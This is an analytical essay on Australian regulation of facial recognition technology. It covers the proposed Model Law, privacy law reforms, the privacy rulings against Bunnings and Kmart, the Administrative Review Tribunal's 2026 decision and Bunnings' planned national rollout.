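In 2020, Jennifer Lee of the American Civil Liberties Union's Washington branch opposed a Washington State law that Davis and colleagues later studied. She wanted a moratorium instead of "weak regulations", and her organisation objected that the law lacked sufficient means of enforcement. The Model Law has better ones, including civil penalties, complaints, audits and a right to sue, although all of these depend on a regulator with enough money.

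Mark Morey, secretary of Unions NSW, did not want to reject the technology outright but feared that employers would use it to watch and punish workers, according to Biometric Update's *Researchers pitch model law for facial recognition to Australian government*. His worry is fair because employees cannot easily avoid a camera at work. The model law addresses it with a right to an alternative without detriment and an extreme rating for facial analysis, though the alternative will help only employees who feel able to ask for it.

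Blanch argues that police scanning deserves less suspicion. In Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation*, he denied that the trial was mass surveillance and called it less intrusive than ordinary CCTV because the system pixelates people who are not on the list and stores nothing about them. Dali Kaafar, who runs a cybersecurity centre at Macquarie University, replied that the system, unlike ordinary cameras, compares every face in view with a database to identify people.

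Blanch has a point about storage, since police cannot later misuse data they have deleted. But the information commissioner's office noted that holding sensitive data even very briefly counts as collecting it. It also warned of "scope creep", such as a move from marked vans to existing CCTV cameras. Deletion would not prevent that, and Bunch, in *AI-assisted face-scanning tech nabbing wanted people*, quoted Blanch as saying that other police commissioners were watching the trial closely.

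Public opinion partly supports both sides. In a national survey that the commissioner's office cited, 57% were comfortable with police using biometrics for public safety, down from 60% in 2023. Over the same period, the share who named facial recognition as their biggest privacy risk rose from 27% to 45%.

In 2021, industry complained that restrictions would cause uncertainty and slow adoption, and it could object to the Model Law's paperwork on the same grounds. Davis and colleagues reply that harmless uses can rely on an existing assessment. They accept that some companies will need to pay for expert advice, which they call "a feature, not a bug" because it encourages investment in checking these systems. Small businesses might not see the expense as a benefit.

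### What governments did after 2022

Davis and colleagues wanted a bill from the federal Attorney-General and thought it could either amend the Privacy Act or stand alone. They preferred the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) as regulator, but thought the Australian Human Rights Commission could also do the job and that existing oversight bodies might supervise police and security agencies.

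*Facial recognition technology: Towards a model law* calls for consistent laws across the states, which is the request that matters most for state police. A federal Act could bind companies and the Australian Federal Police, but each state generally regulates its own agencies. Even if Parliament had passed the Model Law in 2023, it would probably not have covered the vans in Perth without Western Australia's cooperation.

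Lawyers Weekly's *New laws needed to address facial recognition technology* reported that the Human Rights Law Centre had urged Attorney-General Mark Dreyfus to act. Kieran Pender, one of the Centre's lawyers, had sat on the Model Law's expert group. When the government published its review of the Privacy Act in February 2023, UTS (2023) announced that the review had referred positively to the Model Law as a way of striking the right balance. That September, the government agreed, at least in principle, to 106 of the review's 116 proposals, according to JWS's *Second tranche of Australian Privacy Act reform*.

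No facial recognition statute followed. The Identity Verification Services Act 2023 comes closest, but it governs the federal government's own services for checking faces against identity documents. It mainly permits one-to-one verification, and allows one-to-many searches only to protect people with assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses. The Act is much narrower than the 2019 bill that Santow had opposed, but it does not grade uses by risk, require face warrants, or regulate facial recognition in shops or by live police cameras.

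The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024 dealt with 23 of the review's proposals, according to Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026). It created a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy, which took effect on 10 June 2025 (CBP, 2026). The Commission had recommended such a right before the Model Law, so the Model Law was not its source. The new right covers intentional and reckless invasions but not negligent ones, which the Commission had wanted to include.

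In 2026 the government released a further draft for consultation, the Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026*. It would require any collection or use of personal information to be "fair and reasonable in the circumstances". Organisations would have to consider whether people have a genuine choice, whether they could use less information, and whether the effect on privacy is proportionate to the benefit. These questions, which would apply to facial recognition, resemble the Model Law's test for justifying a limit on rights.

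The draft also defines consent as voluntary, informed, current, specific and unambiguous. This is close to the definition Davis and colleagues had borrowed from the OAIC, except that the draft still allows implied consent. The draft amends the small business exemption without abolishing it. It still treats biometric templates, the numerical records that software makes from faces, as sensitive information, but does not extend that protection to all face data, as the Model Law would.

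None of the draft bill's six schedules deals specifically with facial recognition. The Attorney-General's Department's *Privacy Reform*, the accompanying consultation paper, describes roughly 40 proposals, at least 30 of them from the Privacy Act review. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland, in *Modernising Australia's privacy laws for the digital age*, mentioned artificial intelligence and smart glasses but neither facial recognition nor the Model Law. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, expected Parliament to pass the bill by the end of 2026. If it does, Australia will have a stricter general privacy law but no risk levels, public register or face warrant.

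## Facial recognition in Bunnings and Kmart stores

In June 2022 the consumer group CHOICE revealed in *Kmart, Bunnings and The Good Guys using facial recognition technology in stores* that three large Australian retailers were using facial recognition on their customers: the hardware chain Bunnings, the discount department store Kmart and the appliance chain The Good Guys. CHOICE had read the privacy policies of 25 leading chains and asked each whether it used the technology. Only Bunnings confirmed that it did. Kmart and The Good Guys did not reply, so CHOICE identified them from their privacy policies. It could therefore have missed a chain that did not reply and had a vague policy.

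In a survey of 1,034 households that CHOICE ran that March and April, 76% did not know that shops were using facial recognition, and 83% thought shops should have to tell customers. People who suspected it mostly named the supermarkets Coles and Woolworths, which were not among the three retailers. The Bunnings and Kmart stores that CHOICE staff visited had signs at the entrance, but the staff thought most shoppers would miss them.

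Simon McDowell, Bunnings' chief operating officer, told CHOICE that the company used cameras in selected stores to identify people previously involved in "incidents of concern". He said this helped to prevent theft and antisocial behaviour, and that Bunnings informed customers through signs and its online privacy policy. The Good Guys paused its trial later that month.

Santow told CHOICE that even a perfectly accurate system "takes us into the realm of mass surveillance", repeating the second of his arguments from 2021. In September 2022, Davis and colleagues listed the privacy regulator's new investigations of Bunnings and Kmart among the few actions taken over facial recognition under the Privacy Act. They did not say there whether either company had broken the law, but their example of a department store that uses facial recognition to keep out people it has banned is close to what Bunnings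 was doing.

### A shop watchlist under the Model Law

The ratings below apply Davis and colleagues' scheme to a shop that scans everyone at the door and compares them with a watchlist of past offenders. Davis and colleagues did not rate the Bunnings system themselves.

The shop's location is an extreme risk. Searching a watchlist, turning people away and relying on a sign at the door for consent are each at least a significant risk. The performance rating would depend on the software, the cameras and the quality of the stored pictures.

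The location alone makes the use presumptively high-risk and therefore prohibited, even with better software. A retailer could try to rebut the presumption by pointing out that it deletes the facial data of everyone not on the list. Deleting the data makes a breach less likely, but shoppers still lose the anonymity that the rating for place is meant to protect.

The police exception does not cover shops trying to prevent losses, so Bunnings would need the regulator's authorisation. It would still have to let people refuse.

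This duty is a serious problem for a watchlist. The people on the list have the most reason to refuse, so a simple opt-out would defeat the list's purpose. A shop could provide a staffed entrance where a guard checks people who refuse against the list, but a guard cannot memorise hundreds of faces. Asking for identification instead would be at least as intrusive. Home delivery would supply the same goods, but hardly on similar terms for a customer who wants to look at a product before buying it.

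If the shop showed that no alternative was practical, it could turn away anyone who refused to be scanned, but it would still need everyone else's active consent before scanning them. This could work at a members-only warehouse. In an ordinary shop, a watchlist would work only if the regulator could waive the consent requirement as well as the ban. A bill would have to specify whether shop security is one of the rare cases that qualify for a waiver.

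### The 2024 ruling against Bunnings

The Privacy Act already has exceptions to its consent requirement that a shop can use. One applies if it is impracticable to obtain consent and the shop reasonably believes that collecting the data is necessary to lessen or prevent a serious threat to someone's life, health or safety. Another applies if the shop has reason to suspect unlawful activity related to its business and reasonably believes that collecting the data is necessary to take appropriate action. In both, "necessary" means more than helpful or convenient, but less than indispensable.

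The regulator opened its investigations in July 2022. It later dropped a separate investigation into The Good Guys, according to iTnews' *Bunnings breached Australian privacy laws with facial recognition tech*.

Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against Bunnings in a decision dated 29 October 2024. Sparke Helmore's *Facial recognition practices found to breach the Privacy Act* reports that the decision covered 62 stores between November 2018 and November 2021. Kind called facial recognition "the most intrusive option", according to DLA Piper's *Australia in-store facial recognition tech breached Privacy Act* (2024). She acknowledged that it could reduce violence and theft, but considered it disproportionate to scan thousands of people for that purpose. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* reports that she also found that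 customers had not consented, signs were unclear and sometimes missing, and Bunnings lacked proper staff training and a clear policy on the data.

Kind ordered Bunnings not to repeat the practice and to destroy the data, as CHOICE's *Bunnings breached Privacy Act with facial recognition use* (2024) reported. Bunnings (2024) announced the same day that it would seek a review, arguing that it had struck the right balance between privacy and protecting staff, customers and suppliers. It also released footage of customers assaulting its workers.

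### The 2025 ruling against Kmart

Kmart, which Wesfarmers owns along with Bunnings, used the technology mainly against refund fraud. In Kind (2025), *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*, the commissioner describes how the system worked in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022. Cameras took five or six images of each person who came in, and did so again if the person went to the returns counter. Software compared the face at the counter with two databases.

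Kmart used two databases. One held the faces of everyone who had entered a particular store, until Kmart deleted them. If a customer sought a refund in suspicious circumstances, such as without a receipt, staff could check footage of them arriving, presumably to see whether they had carried the item in. The other database was a watchlist of people suspected of refund fraud, which all 28 stores shared.

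Kind accepted that Kmart had reason to suspect fraud and that the manager responsible genuinely believed the system was necessary, but she did not accept that the belief was reasonable. The system could detect only some kinds of refund fraud, and Kmart had not properly explored less intrusive methods, such as moving the returns counter to the entrance, putting radio tags on stock, or insisting on proof of purchase. She also found it disproportionate to scan tens or even hundreds of thousands of people to catch a much smaller group.

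Kind described the value of the fraud prevented as minimal compared with Kmart's annual revenue of $9.2 billion. The published decision redacts the number of cases and the sums involved, so outsiders cannot check this. Wesfarmers' standards called for Kmart to weigh facial recognition against other reasonable options, and Kmart's compliance checklists recorded that the previous loss prevention team "did not hand over any assessments".

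The sign at the door read, "This store has 24-hour CCTV coverage, which includes facial recognition technology." It did not mention refunds. Kind found that Kmart had failed to give proper notice. She ordered it to publish an apology and an explanation of the system, and told it not to repeat the practice.

Kmart has a reasonable reply about alternatives. In August 2024 it began to require proof of purchase when customers changed their minds, partly to reduce fraud without cameras. It claims that threatening incidents related to refunds had risen by 85% by March 2025 (Stayner and Kuang, *Regulator says Kmart's use of facial recognition technology breached privacy laws*). Kind answered that any method of refusing refunds can provoke some customers, which is true but does not show that every method provokes them equally. Kmart's count is also weak evidence that cameras would have done better,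 since staff would still have been refusing refunds.

In *Unlawful*, Kmart told SBS News that it was disappointed, and that thefts were increasing and often came with antisocial behaviour or violence. Santow welcomed the ruling as "a landmark determination". He told Stayner and Kuang that companies should try the "whole bunch of other things" they could do about theft and fraud before turning to facial recognition, because those may intrude less on privacy. His argument is essentially the necessity test in the Model Law.

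### Why the Tribunal sided with Bunnings

On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal, which can reconsider a regulator's decision on its merits, overturned Kind's main finding against Bunnings. It held that Bunnings could scan customers without consent for the limited purpose of fighting retail crime and protecting people in its stores from violence and abuse. The Tribunal weighed the considerations differently from Kind, although according to the OAIC it used the same ones: whether the system was suitable, whether less intrusive alternatives existed, and whether the intrusion was proportionate.

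A case study in the OAIC's *Facial Recognition Technology: a guide to assessing the privacy risks* (2026) sets out the Tribunal's reasoning. Bunnings showed that alerts let staff remove known offenders early, which led to fewer violent incidents than confronting them after a theft or threat. The Tribunal thought this benefit was real, even though the system could recognise only a fairly small share of all offenders. It was also satisfied that staff checks adequately reduced the risk of acting on a false match. The London police trials are a reason for some caution about that finding, because officers stopped the wrong people even after human checks.

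In considering alternatives to facial recognition, the Tribunal found that Bunnings' security problems were "significantly different from that of most other retailers". Its stores are large, have several entrances and let customers drive in. They also sell axes, drills and screwdrivers, which offenders can use as weapons. Security experts thought no other measure would identify repeat offenders consistently. On proportionality, Bunnings took only a few milliseconds to delete the facial data of people who were not on the watchlist, whereas Kmart had kept everyone's.

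The Tribunal and Kind seem to disagree about how to define the goal. Kmart had described its "appropriate action" partly as finding out whether a customer was on its watchlist. Kind rejected this as circular, since any method looks necessary if the goal already includes it. She defined the goal as preventing fraudulent refunds, which Kmart could pursue in other ways. The Tribunal emphasised that no other control could identify repeat offenders "in the way that FRT [facial recognition technology] did", which comes close to the reasoning Kind had rejected. But Bunnings had a stronger case than Kmart, because it had evidence that recognising offenders early reduced violence.

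The Tribunal still upheld the findings that Bunnings had failed to notify customers properly and had inadequate privacy policies. National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026) notes that Bunnings had also breached the Privacy Act by not carrying out a formal, documented risk assessment. The Model Law would have required one before Bunnings switched the cameras on. The Tribunal also agreed with the regulator that even a momentary scan counts as collecting personal information, so a shop cannot avoid the Act by deleting scans quickly.

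Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal's Bunnings decision*, she told other retailers to treat the ruling as "a useful case study, rather than a green light". Kmart's case is still before the Tribunal, with hearings due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* (2026).

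The Model Law's authorisation process might well have produced similar results. Bunnings had a serious safety problem and good evidence that its system helped, so it could plausibly have met even the stricter test of necessity. Kmart probably could not have. The main difference is that the regulator would have decided before any scanning began. Bunnings started scanning faces in 2018, and the first ruling on whether it could do so came six years later.

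### The July 2026 guidance

The OAIC rewrote its guide for retailers on 29 July 2026 to take account of the Tribunal's decision. It does not ban facial recognition in shops, but it interprets the exceptions narrowly. A sign alone does not generally establish consent, and scanning every customer is not a proportionate response to minor misconduct without violence or repeat offending. A retailer must consider other measures, such as guards, better CCTV or court orders against known offenders, even if they would be less effective.

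Under the guide, chains can assess similar stores together, but they need to consider differences in size, layout, goods and the history of threats, and cannot assume that evidence from one store is enough for all of them. They should also keep measuring whether the system works, tell customers specifically that they are using facial recognition and why, and normally delete non-matches immediately.

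These questions resemble those in the Model Law's impact assessment. But the OAIC only "strongly recommends" that organisations publish their assessments, and a retailer does not have to register one or get approval before it starts scanning. Consumer groups may find it hard, then, to check whether a chain has considered each store separately.

By September 2026, Coles and Woolworths were also running facial recognition trials, according to the Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026). Some shoppers had wrongly suspected both chains of using the technology in 2022. Supermarkets sell fewer tools such as axes than Bunnings does, and customers can seldom drive into them, so they would have to rely on different evidence to justify using it.

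### The national rollout

On 1 December 2026 Bunnings announced that it would put facial recognition in most of its Australian stores. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports that the rollout will start in South Australia in February 2027 and Victoria in mid-2027, then reach the other states and territories later that year. The system will compare everyone who enters with a watchlist of known offenders and permanently delete non-matches within two seconds. Two seconds is longer than the few milliseconds the Tribunal considered, but probably not long enough to change its conclusion.

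Bunnings says it recorded 8,066 threatening, aggressive, intimidating or violent events in its Australian stores in 2025–26, or about 22 a day. Managing director Mike Schneider said that repeat offenders were regularly responsible and that every incident had "a human cost". Alongside facial recognition, the company plans to add more entry and exit gates and keep using guards and body-worn cameras.

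The Australian Retail Council, an industry body, makes a broader case for the technology. Kelly (2026), in *Retailers welcome WA's facial recognition tech trail*, reports the council's figures that 10% of offenders commit about 60% of retail crime and that repeat offenders are up to four times as likely to be violent. If that is right, a short watchlist could prevent a lot of harm. The council's polling found that 81% of Australians support using the technology to identify people who have threatened shop staff with a weapon. But that question is about the people shops are looking for, and respondents might answer differently if asked about scanning everyone else.

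Tom Sulston of the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch told Information Age that no use of facial recognition in public places is responsible. He called the technology "privacy-invasive, unreliable, and fundamentally racist", and warned that employers could use it on their own staff, for example to time toilet breaks. "Unreliable" is too sweeping a description of the best current software, though error rates still differ between racial groups. His warning about staff is a good reason to hold Bunnings to the limited purpose the Tribunal approved.

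John Pane, chair of Electronic Frontiers Australia, argued that Bunnings already has cameras and that cameras help investigate crime, not prevent it. The Tribunal's evidence is against him on prevention, since ordinary cameras do not alert staff when a known offender walks in. He is more persuasive when he objects that the system treats every customer as a suspect until it clears them. Evidence about violence can show that the system is justified despite this drawback, but the drawback remains.

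The evidence for scanning in most stores is also less clear than the evidence about the original 62. According to the OAIC's summary of the Tribunal case, staff in a Bunnings store faced threats or abuse at least every two to three days. At that rate, a store would have roughly 120 to 180 events a year, and 45 to 67 stores would account for all 8,066. Bunnings has many more stores than that, so either the average store is much calmer or the company now counts events differently. The total also does not show how many events involved someone already on a watchlist, which are the only ones the system could have helped to prevent.

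To follow the guide, Bunnings would need to answer these questions for each store. The OAIC told Information Age that it had learned of the plan but had no part in "endorsing or approving" it. The Model Law would have required Bunnings to get that approval before February, whereas the Privacy Act allows it to start scanning and defend its reasons later.
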